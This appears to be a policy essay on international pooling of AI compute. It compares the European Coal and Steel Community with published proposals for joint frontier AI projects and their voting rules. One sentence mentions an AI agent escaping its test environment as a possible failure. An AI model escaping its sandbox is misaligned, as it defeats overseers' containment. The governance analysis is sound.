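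Andrew Moravcsik's *The Choice for Europe* (1998) is the most developed intergovernmental account. It explains the main European treaties and settlements, from the 1950s to the agreement on a single currency, in three steps. Domestic economic interests, especially those of producers, determine what each government wants. Governments then bargain, and those that need a deal least get the best terms. Finally, they give powers to common institutions to make sure everyone keeps their promises. On this view, brokering by the Commission matters little, because governments can usually work out a deal themselves.

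E-International Relations' *Explaining European Integration* objects that Moravcsik leaves out how earlier integration changes what governments want. A firm that has built its business around a common market will lobby for different things than it did before. Schmitter goes further, arguing that if Moravcsik counted cross-border firms and associations among the domestic interests, his approach would be almost the same as neofunctionalism. The disagreement is then mostly about how much one agreement changes the interests that shape the next. In Europe, earlier agreements seem to have changed those interests quite a lot, but over decades, and every large transfer of power still required governments to sign a treaty.

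### Voters and crises

Early neofunctionalists thought the public would accept whatever its leaders agreed on, which they called a "permissive consensus". Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks argued in 2009 that this had given way to a "constraining dissensus". Once integration affected immigration, money and national identity, parties could win votes by opposing it, and governments had to negotiate with referendums and elections in mind. French and Dutch voters, for example, rejected a proposed European constitution in 2005.

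Schmitter had also expected integration to become a public controversy. He predicted that governments at risk of losing office would prefer to expand the common institutions' tasks rather than reduce them. Britain is a counterexample. Its government called a referendum in 2016, lost it, and took the country out of the European Union in 2020. Britain's exit also contradicts Haas and Lindberg's initial assumption that spillover was irreversible. A compute pool could not count on public indifference either, since data centres use a lot of electricity and voters already have views on AI.

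Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier combined the two schools in 2016 under the name "failing forward". In their account, governments bargain and settle for an incomplete institution because the most reluctant member will accept nothing more. The gaps later cause a crisis. Governments then find it easier to add a missing piece than to give up what they have built, but they bargain over that piece too, so it is also incomplete. For instance, the euro began without a common bank supervisor or a permanent rescue fund, and its members created both only after the debt crisis began around 2010.

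Failing forward fits the European record better than either older theory, but it would be a dangerous way to govern AI. The euro's members could survive a crisis and repair the institution afterwards, but a pool meant to prevent a catastrophic accident might not get another chance if one happened. Smaller failures, such as a stolen model or an agent that escapes its test environment, could still push members to close gaps.

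### Do shared organisations prevent armed conflict?

Joining the same organisation might make two countries less likely to fight, even if their cooperation never spreads to other industries. Researchers test this with records of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They usually check whether pairs of countries that belong to more of the same organisations have fewer disputes, allowing for factors such as trade, distance and whether both are democracies.

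Early results conflicted. In *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?* (2004), Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom suggested that this was partly because researchers had counted all organisations alike. They sorted organisations by purpose and by institutional strength, which ranged from little more than regular meetings to the power to intervene in disputes. Organisations with a security mandate and strong institutions were associated with fewer disputes, but shared membership in general did not reliably protect against them. They explained this with bargaining theory, in which states fight because they misjudge each other's strength or resolve, or cannot trust each other's promises. Organisations that do little more than hold meetings do little to solve either problem.

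Yoram Haftel's *Designing for Peace* (2007) compared regional economic organisations in the 1980s and 1990s. Members had fewer militarised disputes when their organisation covered a wider range of economic activity and when senior officials met regularly. This is the closest statistical support for Haas, but it also suggests that an organisation limited to one industry would do less to prevent disputes.

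*The Influence of International Organizations on Militarized Dispute Initiation and Duration* finds that, between 1950 and 2000, countries that shared more memberships in international organisations had shorter disputes, even after accounting for some pairs being more likely to start one. Organisations designed to make commitments believable shortened disputes, while those that could only give each side better information about the other had no effect on their length. If that carries over to AI, inspections of rivals' data centres would need to be backed by penalties. However, the result concerns disputes that had already begun, and information may do more to prevent them.

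All these studies have trouble separating cause from effect, because countries that get on well join organisations together and countries in conflict avoid or leave them. *The networked peace* adds that counting the memberships each pair shares is a problem, because states belong to clusters with many organisations in common. The whole cluster may matter more than the ties between any two members. France and Germany, for example, are hard to separate from the dense set of European and Atlantic organisations around them, so the statistics are little help in predicting what one new body would do alone.

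The studies also measure armed disputes, not races. Two countries can avoid any threat of force while each spends heavily to overtake the other. The United States and China both belong to the United Nations, the World Trade Organization and many other bodies, yet they still compete over AI.

### What a compute pool would need next

Functional spillover from compute depends on what a pool could not do without, and on whether members had a cheaper way to get it.

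The need for electricity creates only weak pressure to cooperate on energy too. Members would argue about where to put a large cluster and who should pay for its power. But the host could sign a supply contract or build a power station next door, so nobody would need to merge national grids.

The pool would have to keep buying chips, so members would have a reason to order together and coordinate their export rules. But they could not bring the whole supply chain under common control unless the pool included American chip designers, the Taiwanese factories that make the chips, and the Dutch firm ASML, whose machines print the finest circuits. If some of these countries stayed out, members would have to choose between loyalty to their partners and good terms with an outsider, a choice Haas identified in 1976.

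Partners who shared model weights would find it hard to avoid cooperating on security clearance. With Khan's theft in mind, they would want common rules on who could work with the weights, and probably a say over each other's background checks. A government might have to let its foreign partners decide that one of its own citizens was a risk. Niemann lists attachment to sovereignty among the forces that can stop spillover, and that attachment would be strong here.

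Common testing would matter most for the race. Partners who trained a model together would have to agree on whether it was safe to release, so they would need shared tests. If private labs in the same countries faced weaker tests, they could release similar models first, and the pool's staff and users would have a reason to demand the same tests for everyone. If they succeeded, shared ownership of one data centre would have led to shared rules for companies outside it. But Niemann and Schmitter stress that functional pressure does not determine what governments do. Members could instead remove the disadvantage by weakening the pool's own tests, which would be easier but less safe.

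Nothing in neofunctionalism implies that further integration would be cautious. Haas expected interest groups to support a common institution because it gave them what they wanted. The groups around a compute pool would include researchers, start-ups, chip suppliers and the regions that hosted data centres, and most of them would want more compute. The pool's officials would have an interest in running a bigger project. Political spillover could therefore produce a larger and more united AI programme without any limits on it. Safety testers and insurers might push for limits, but they would need some formal power in the pool from the beginning.

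Spillover is also slow. If the computing power of newly sold chips keeps doubling every nine months, it will grow 256-fold in six years, roughly the time between the coal and steel treaty and the treaties of 1957. Governments that expect to add the important powers later may find the race decided by then.

### Rivals and allies

Haas's conditions and Schmitter's additions hold unevenly among the countries that might share compute:

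| Condition | United States and China | United States and its allies |
|---|---|---|
| Economies that depend on each other | Yes in general trade, but both governments are trying to reduce their dependence in chips | Yes, including in chips |
| Competitive elections and free interest groups | Only in the United States | In most of them |
| Similar ideologies | No | Mostly |
| Interests open to bargaining | A few, such as preventing accidents or terrorist use | Many, including money, sites, contracts and access |
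| Gains that go to different members at different times | Unlikely if each wants to be first | Doubtful, since about 72% of AI compute is in the United States |
| External security handled by another body | No | Largely, but through alliances that depend on the United States |

The United States and China meet few of the conditions for spillover. Chinese firms have interests of their own, but they cannot openly join American firms in pressing both governments for a common authority, as Haas's theory requires. Spillover would have to come from officials, through regular contact on a narrow technical task. Lindberg's work on committees gives some reason to think that such contact helps, but the officials he studied worked for friendly governments that had already agreed to build something together.

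A group of middle-sized democracies that excludes the United States fits the conditions best. Its members are less unequal to one another, many already share institutions, and they have plenty to trade. Their cooperation could well expand from a shared data centre to joint purchasing, security rules and testing. But the leading AI companies are mostly American and Chinese, so cooperation would spread most easily among countries that are not leading the race.

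Trust is the hardest condition for the United States and China to meet. The European governments Schmitter described could ignore small differences in who gained more because none expected another to use force. American troops and NATO had helped to reassure France about West Germany, but no outside power could do the same for the United States and China. The two countries would have to fear each other less before cooperation on a compute pool could be expected to spread to other industries.

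## Is compute enough like coal and steel for the lesson to carry over?

Countries need large amounts of compute for industry and military power, and inspectors can count it. Coal and steel were the same in both respects, which mattered a great deal to Schuman. Compute differs from them in how long it lasts, what happens to its products, who owns it and how tightly it limits what people can build. Most of these differences would make a compute pool harder to run than the Coal and Steel Community was, but a few would make it easier.

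### Assets that lose value within a few years

Miners can work a coal seam for decades, but according to *Federated Coordination for European AI Infrastructure*, data centre owners typically replace their hardware every three to four years. The old chips still run, but newer ones do the same work faster and with less electricity. The European Union already faces this problem with its planned AI gigafactories, five large data centres for training frontier models. Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou (2026), in *The AI Gigafactory*, warn that these will open in 2028 at the earliest, so their chips could be out of date before they are used.

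A pool would therefore lose importance unless its members kept buying chips. If the world total doubled every nine months, as the computing power of newly sold chips does, members who started with 20% of the world's compute and bought no more would have 10% after nine months and 1.25% after three years. The Community's founders could write a fifty-year treaty about mines that already existed, but members of a compute pool would have to find money for new chips every year or so. Any of them could use a round of purchases to bargain or drop out.

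The short life of chips also has an advantage for joint ownership. A government that seized a coal mine would have had fuel for decades, but a seized data centre would lose its value unless the government could buy new chips. Whoever controls the supply of new chips therefore has some power over a member that breaks the rules. Cutting off that supply takes a year or two to have much effect, which may be too slow if the member is close to a decisive capability.

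Chips are also easier to move than coal. Computing equipment makes up most of the cost of a data centre and sells for similar prices worldwide, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out, so most of a data centre's value could leave the country by air. This makes chips easier to smuggle, but it also lets partners spread them across several countries so that no single government could seize them all, which the Community's founders could not do with the Ruhr.

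Grid connections are much harder to move. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre over $500 million during its life, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. Among the countries they compare, Germany does worst because its projects take longest. A pool that shared out sites to keep every member happy, as Euratom did with its research centre, would lose a lot of money to such delays.

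### A product that everyone can have at once

A tonne of steel can go into a bridge or a tank, but not both. In a shortage, every tonne that the High Authority allocated to French mills would have meant a tonne less for German ones. But ten countries that train a model together can each have a full copy, so they have one less thing to argue about.

Copying also makes model weights almost impossible for a compute pool to take back, whereas the High Authority could have stopped next month's coal deliveries to a firm or country, at least on paper. A member could help pay for one training run, copy the weights and leave with the full value of everybody's contribution. Even enriched uranium, a closer parallel than steel because of its military uses, is a physical material that inspectors can weigh. Overall, easy copying hurts a pool of rivals but helps a pool of friends, who worry less about what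 a partner might do with its copy.

### Partners who need each other less

France had iron ore but too little coking coal. West Germany had the coal and wanted equal status, which France could help to grant. The United States and China have no similar trade to make in compute, because the United States has most of the world's supply and does not need Chinese chips. The lack of such a trade is a serious obstacle to a compute pool that includes both countries.

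The United States does depend on its allies to make AI chips. According to the Global Governance Institute's *The Illusion of AI Sovereignty* (2026), Taiwan's TSMC makes 90% of the leading-edge ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print them, and it relies on more than 5,000 suppliers, including the German lens maker Zeiss. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips use, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and tools. The Institute recommends that Europe treat ASML as a choke point and join forces with Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Britain.

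These countries have less power over the United States than the Ruhr gave West Germany over France. A steelworks that loses its coke stops within weeks. If the Netherlands stopped exporting ASML's machines, the ones already in factories could keep printing chips, and the shortage would build over years. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments would also take a large risk, since ASML's machines contain American parts and Taiwan relies on American weapons. The European Union has joined a US-led agreement on chip supply, and critics quoted in The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* fear that this ties Europe to American export controls.

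Chipmaking therefore gives the United States and its allies a reason to cooperate, and the allies a claim to be consulted. It does little to bring in China, which the export controls are meant to hold back.

### Owners who are richer than the pool

Many firms mined coal and made steel in the six countries, and the High Authority could not stop most of them from breaking its price rules. Far fewer companies own frontier compute, so an inspectorate could identify them all and station people at their largest sites, which would make rules easier to enforce.

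Buying a large share of their machines would be expensive. In June 2026 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute that year, or some 2% of US GDP. They put worldwide spending on data centres, including by governments, at almost $1 trillion.

The EU's gigafactory scheme is worth €20 billion, roughly what the American companies spend in two weeks. According to Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou, the EU may pay at most 17% of a gigafactory's capital costs, with the host country matching it. Private partners pay the other two thirds and all the running costs, and receive most of the computing time. Even if the full €20 billion went on construction, the EU would pay at most €3.4 billion. The EU's smaller AI factories, which mainly serve scientific research, have up to 25,000 advanced chips each, according to CEPS's *EU Plans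 for AI (Giga)factories* (2025). xAI built its Colossus cluster in 122 days and put 200,000 chips in it.

A public body with budgets like these could not own enough compute to affect the race, but it could afford to regulate compute. A 1% levy like the High Authority's, charged on the $670 billion, would raise $6.7 billion a year, enough for a large inspectorate and a good deal of safety research.

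### How far compute limits capability

A country's steel production roughly determined how many tanks it could build, because engineers could not halve the steel in a tank every year. Chip supply is a much less reliable limit on AI, since developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives unusually good data on the pace of AI progress. It reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly they predict text they have not seen. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct next word or word fragment (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-4 scored about 0.91, equivalent to giving the correct word or fragment a typical probability of 40%. A later model that began to produce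 groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76, or 47%.

Two days later METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), using OpenAI's results for 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take nearly three years at the old pace and about five months at the new one. By comparison, the six governments took just over two years to get from Schuman's speech to a working High Authority.

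OpenAI plotted loss against dates, so METR's result does not by itself show that chips matter less. Raschka would have liked to see loss plotted against training compute, which would help to separate better methods from bigger runs. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and put spare compute to use. That explanation fits the data well, because OpenAI's loss barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Mowshowitz also quotes a METR employee who thinks that efficiency gains are a very large part of the acceleration, and mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured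 it.

If gw is right, the sudden jump may not continue, and compute was still an important limit. But under either explanation, a pool that had frozen OpenAI's stock of chips at the end of 2025 might not have prevented the jump, because the company could have used better methods or chips it already had.

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also treats loss as an incomplete basis for a limit. If a limit stopped labs from lowering their loss, they would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning instead. Both stages use chips, so a pool that counted all of a project's compute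 would be harder to get around in this way.

### What better algorithms do to a pool

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of getting more from each chip. The access effect is that a model with any given capability becomes cheaper to train, so more people can train one. The performance effect is that everyone gets better results from the compute they have, so the largest owners can still reach new capabilities first.

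Suppose a pool has ten times as much compute as an outsider, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year for both. The outsider can match the pool's best current training run after 2.1 years, or after one year if efficiency grows tenfold a year. By then the pool is training something far stronger, and still has ten times the outsider's compute. Faster algorithms therefore shorten the time for which a pool could keep a particular capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, from everyone else, though the pool may still keep its lead.

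Good evidence supports the access effect. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had limited access to the best chips, yet it finished the final training run of its V3 model in 2.788 million chip-hours, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. A cluster of 25,000 such chips, the size of one EU AI factory, could repeat that run in under five days. The chip-hour figure excludes earlier experiments. MIT IDE (2026) predicts that cheaply trained models will approach the performance of the best ones because each extra dollar of compute buys less improvement than the last. Its brief appeared in January, just before OpenAI's progress sped up.

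Some techniques give larger gains to developers with more chips. Epoch AI credits the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with a 10- to 50-fold efficiency gain at large scale, and finds that some other innovations do nothing for small training runs or harm them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that improves a small run by 10% but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. A small developer could copy that technique but would gain only the 10%.

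Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested where past gains came from by training small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Anyone can download a public dataset, so this result supports the access effect, but the models were too small to show gains from techniques that work only at large scale.

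Greater efficiency can also make each chip more valuable by letting it do more useful work. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought that compute prices might be rising for this reason, although growing demand could also raise them. Compute probably remains close to decisive in a race to be first, but it is a weak and weakening barrier to a dangerous capability eventually spreading.

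### The number of copies a country can run

A country that obtains a rival's model still needs chips to run it. If one copy takes 50 chips, a country with a million chips can run 20,000 copies, and a country with 100,000 chips can run 2,000. If the United States and China both used all their chips to run the same model, the United States could run about seven copies for each one in China.

How much this matters depends on the task. One copy of a model may be enough to find a flaw in a power grid's software, but checking all of a country's software, or doing the office work of a large economy, takes a great many. Reasoning models add to the demand because they need extra compute for each question. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that these models drove an acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined.

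AI research may be the most important task of all. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson treats this as evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop extra AI labour from being useful, though he thinks such a shortage could still appear later. Because AI labour runs on chips, a country with many more of them could run more AI researchers and widen its lead, even if its rival had stolen the same model.

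Companies are finding buyers for inference. SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm quoted by ICLE, estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $44 billion by spring 2026. Its gross margin on inference rose from below 40% to above 70%.

Inference is the part of AI most like coal, because nobody can copy an hour of chip time. Partners could divide chip time by a formula, as the High Authority would have divided coal in a shortage, and they could cut off a member that broke the rules. That member could keep its copy of the weights but would have fewer chips to run it on.

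### The form that fits

The Coal and Steel Community's basic design, in which owners kept their plants and followed common rules, suits compute better than joint ownership does. A common authority would need to limit the largest training runs, inspect data centres and have a say over who receives new chips, but it would not need to own any compute.

An AI authority's compute limits would also have to fall over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run in three years will need only a twenty-seventh of today's compute for an equally capable model, so a fixed limit would soon allow the models it was meant to prevent. If the authority used the voting rules that let the largest coal producers block output limits in 1959, it would have to win approval for a lower limit every year. It would be better if the founding treaty lowered the limits on a schedule and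 required a vote to stop the reductions.

Joint ownership is a reasonable choice for countries that mainly want inference. Several of them could buy a cluster together, agree in advance how to divide its time and replace the chips every few years. This would give them computing power that some could not afford alone, but it would not slow anyone else's training.

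## What joint AI projects have been proposed, and what would members give up?

Most published plans for pooling frontier AI would have governments build the most capable models together, sharing money, chips, secrets and control, which goes further than setting common rules for national data centres. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes one laboratory backed by both countries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (MacAskill, 2026) describes an American-led body modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) favours a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies. The *Blueprint* by Abecassis and colleagues leaves out both the United States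 and China, and *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, estimates the cost of a European laboratory.

| Design | Members | Money | Data centres | Decisions | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint US-China lab | The two countries | Both governments, no stated budget | Not stated | Not stated | One base model, adjusted into a version for each country |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, and others who buy in | Members pay in proportion to their shares | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Votes follow shares, with 52% for the United States | Online access for members and cooperative outsiders |
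| US-led partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | Governments and private investors | In the United States | The United States decides after consulting the others | Online access, or weights licensed to approved bodies in each country |
| *Blueprint* | Mid-sized economies | Cash, chips, data or staff | A few core sites | Left to the founders | Left to the founders, probably by licence |
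| CERN for AI | EU members, perhaps others later | €30 to 35 billion over three years | One to five campuses | Left to a later paper | Open for most research, restricted for risky models |

Three of the five plans give no voting rule, although the voting rule largely determines how much control a member gives up.

### One laboratory for two superpowers

Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States and China would no longer be racing if they had the same model. If the United States built a better model and gave China a copy, China would catch up at once. A simple promise to share would fail, because either country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one. They therefore want the joint laboratory to be the best in the world, so that anyone with its latest model is at the frontier. They reject disarmament because they think frontier models, unlike missiles, have civilian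 uses even more valuable than their military ones.

The laboratory would merge the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of a leading American developer and a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into it. It would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, each suited to one country's politics and values. The countries would split inference compute about equally so that each could run a similar number of copies of the model.

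The United States currently has 72% of the world's AI compute and China has 10%. The equal split would require the United States to transfer 31% of the world's AI compute to China, or let China acquire new chips equal to 62% of the current total. Goldstein and Salib don't say whether the split would cover all inference or only the laboratory's own chips. Splitting only the laboratory's chips would be easier to accept, but it would leave the United States with most of the advantage that the split is supposed to remove.

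One of the countries could also secretly run a better laboratory. Goldstein and Salib reply that nobody could overtake the joint laboratory, because it would have the best researchers and the most compute. But the cheating country's government would already have the joint model and could spend a much smaller sum on improving it. Researchers returning from the joint laboratory could also bring its latest methods. Progress at the joint laboratory would therefore help a member that cheated.

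The joint laboratory would also have to stay ahead of private companies. Goldstein and Salib expect state funding and helpful regulation to quickly give it the world's largest stock of compute. That was optimistic even in 2025, and the biggest American technology companies have since raised their spending. Two governments could probably overtake them only by redirecting chips that Google, Microsoft and others had planned to buy.

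Belfield calls a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of the risk of espionage and theft. Goldstein and Salib see the exchange of ideas between the two countries' researchers as a benefit, which is reasonable as long as both countries stay in the project. Still, theirs is the only one of the five plans that treats the two main rivals as equals, and so the only one that would give China a good reason to stop racing the United States.

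### A majority owner and eight partners

MacAskill's plan is for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries whose companies are essential to chipmaking (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). He leaves out China because he presumes the United States would refuse to have it as a founder, and Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later.

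The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He thinks the larger lead would be worth it because it would let the project pause for a few months at dangerous points.

Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. Forethought's draft treaty sets the limit for outside training at 10²⁷ calculations, about 50 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Anyone who wanted to exceed it would need the project's approval, and inspectors would check that the new model could not do much to automate AI research.

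MacAskill worries that the United States might take over the project once it had AGI. The leaders of every founding country would therefore hold kill switches for the data centres, and each founding country would keep part of the encrypted weights, so that decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders to agree. These safeguards would have to work against the United States even though it would host half the machines.

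Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they stopped training frontier models and did not attack members. These countries could buy restricted access to the project's models and trade in AI products. Members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty and would share 10% of the project's equity with them, half divided equally among countries and half by population. Countries that refused these conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

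By that formula, China would get about 1% of the equity for free. Quarter shares make two rivals noticeably more careful in the extended Armstrong model, but a 1% share would hardly change China's incentives. China could buy more, up to the 23% on sale to all non-founders, but it would still give up its own frontier developers for a minority stake in an American-led project.

### What 52% of the votes would decide

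Forethought divides the equity as follows:

- 52% for the United States
- 15% for the other eight founders together
- 10% for countries in good standing
- 23% for sale to non-founders, including companies, although only countries can vote.

An ordinary decision takes a simple majority. The United States could pass one alone, and the others could not pass anything without it.

A major decision takes two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. The draft treaty counts these as major:

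- choosing the company that develops AGI
- limits on the written principles that the AI follows, for instance to stop it being loyal to one country or person
- deploying a model, releasing its weights or passing the intellectual property to a company
- excluding a would-be member, or ruling on whether an outside country is in good standing
- enforcing the treaty or amending it.

America's allies would have real influence over deployment. Suppose the United States wants to deploy a new model, and countries have bought all the equity on sale. The United States has 52% of the votes and needs another 14.7 points. If Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and Germany agree, it has the six founders it needs. But if the eight smaller founders have equal stakes, those five add only 9.4 points, so the United States must find about 5 more among the remaining countries. The votes of all eight would bring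 the total to 67%, just enough to approve deployment.

That influence depends on who buys the equity. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity could carry votes, and the American 52% would be 67.5% of that. The United States would then meet the two-thirds requirement alone. Its share would be higher still if the 10% for countries in good standing carried no votes. The draft treaty seems to imply this, since it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. The project would also sell its equity in stages, so the same problem could arise at the start, before other countries had bought any.

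The need for six founders to agree would then be the only check, but the draft treaty omits it and requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that text, the United States could end up making every decision alone, including changes to the treaty. This may be a drafting mistake, since MacAskill describes the plan as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. Negotiators could fix it by adding the founders' vote to the treaty, or by capping the American share of votes regardless of who bought the rest.

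Some important decisions would count as ordinary rather than major, including whether to start a training run, how large to make it and whether to approve a large run outside the project. The United States could make these decisions alone, within a safety policy passed with two thirds of the votes. A founder that wanted to slow the project down would probably want a say before training as well as before deployment, because a dangerous model can cause harm or be stolen before anyone deploys it.

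Even this much sharing might be more than the leading country would accept. MacAskill's plan would offer the United States lower costs, foreign researchers and first claim on new chips. He also lists threats that allies could make, such as withholding chipmaking machines, closing their markets to American AI or building their own project. He admits that many of these threats look unlikely now, but thinks governments would act differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all their power. He adds that the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up so little. Such small concessions would make the plan easier for the United States to accept, but the plan would also restrain it less.

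### Did American control of Intelsat fade?

MacAskill's draft treaty is meant to be temporary. Members would agree on permanent terms within five years after AGI arrives or by 2045, whichever came first. He takes the idea from Intelsat, the international satellite organization whose history he and Rose Hadshar describe in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

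In the early 1960s the United States led in communications satellites but was behind the Soviet Union in the wider space race. The Kennedy administration wanted a quick success and a network that reached developing countries. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which would mainly have served rich countries. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, Comsat, to build a global system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim agreement.

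The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) assigned the United States 61% of the costs and votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Comsat managed the system. New members' shares could not exceed 17% in total, which kept the American share just above half.

The United States needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes for fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the type of satellite. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. But if the members were deadlocked after sixty days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5%, and the United States could go ahead without any European votes. It seldom had to use its voting power, because the members made most decisions unanimously.

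Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969. Negotiations on a permanent treaty began that year, and the treaty took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and ended Comsat's role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979. The text published by the United Nations gave each country one vote in an assembly that ruled on treaty amendments, while votes on the board still depended on use of the satellites. SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*, an archival history, describes the United States as still the dominant power under the new terms.

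The American share of the votes fell from 61% to at most 40% in nine years. This is good evidence that a leading country will sometimes honour a promise to renegotiate, since the United States could have kept its majority by stalling. The interim agreement was to stay in force until its replacement was ready.

The United States' reasons for accepting less control over the satellite project later on apply less well to AGI. It cared most about the early choices, especially which type of satellite to use, and everyone expected other countries' satellite technology to catch up. It also wanted to win over other countries during the Cold War, which gave it a reason to be generous. Forethought acknowledges that if the American lead in AI grew, the United States might be less willing to give up later control in exchange for control over early choices.

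The timing would also be worse for the smaller founders than it was in Intelsat, whose members renegotiated while the technology was still developing. The permanent terms in MacAskill's proposal could be set as late as five years after AGI, when the majority owner might no longer need its partners' money, researchers or chips. The smaller founders would be safer if the American share were scheduled to fall on fixed dates before then.

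Intelsat was an organisation of states until 2001, when its members privatised it. It had lost business to national and regional satellite systems and then to fibre-optic cables.

### An American project with paying partners

Belfield doubts that the United States would give its allies a formal vote. He expects it to reject unanimity, one vote per country and weighted voting like the International Monetary Fund's, for fear of gridlock or of being outvoted. In his plan, the American government decides after consulting its partners.

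His model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with Britain, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway. Each partner belongs to one of three tiers, depending partly on how much it pays. Its tier affects how much technology it receives, which subcontracts it can bid for and how soon it gets aircraft.

The AI partnership would begin with one cluster and one training run, and build larger ones only if that went well. All its clusters would be in the United States, where American security agencies would protect them. Members could use the models online. Alternatively, the project could send the weights to approved companies or agencies in each country, and inspectors would check that nobody copied them or retrained them for dangerous uses.

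Belfield compares this plan with leaving AI to private companies and with a purely American government project. He ranks the partnership first on five of seven criteria, including safety and the risk of conflict, and second on security. The rankings are his own judgements, but he acknowledges the plan's main weakness by ranking it last on feasibility.

The worst feature for the allies is that they would pay without getting a vote. Belfield answers that they could set conditions before joining, object later and leave if the United States ignored them. Without the allies, the project would lose money, researchers and perhaps chipmaking equipment, so the United States would have to keep most of them reasonably content. This argument is convincing for the early years, but once the clusters were running and the United States had the models, a partner that left would lose its access and do the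 project little harm.

Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Belfield notes that the United States excluded them from its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. He thinks today's allies could threaten to build a joint AI project of their own, but he calls this a second-best choice and doubts the threat would be credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection.

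### Building without the United States

The *Blueprint* proposes a joint project from the start, whereas Belfield's allies might only form one later. Members could contribute money, computing capacity, data or staff. Their rights to use the models could be equal or depend on what they contributed. Appointed managers would run the project day to day without needing every government's approval for each step. Abecassis and colleagues also want the project to avoid renting foreign-owned chips where possible, since the owner could cut off access.

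Some members would prefer to keep sensitive data at home. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the *Blueprint*, describes French and British work on federated learning, in which each country's computers train on local data and contribute to a shared model. But Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. The *Blueprint* therefore still calls for a few large sites, fewer than the number of members.

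A cheaper option is to use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Abecassis and colleagues concede that the best of these are only about three months behind closed models on some measures, but they argue that licences can forbid important uses, as Meta's did for most military applications of its Llama models. They also expect governments to stop companies from publishing weights once the models become dangerous enough. The second point is stronger because it would apply even to a company that wanted to keep publishing. But it is a forecast, and a country could reasonably use the free models until that happens.

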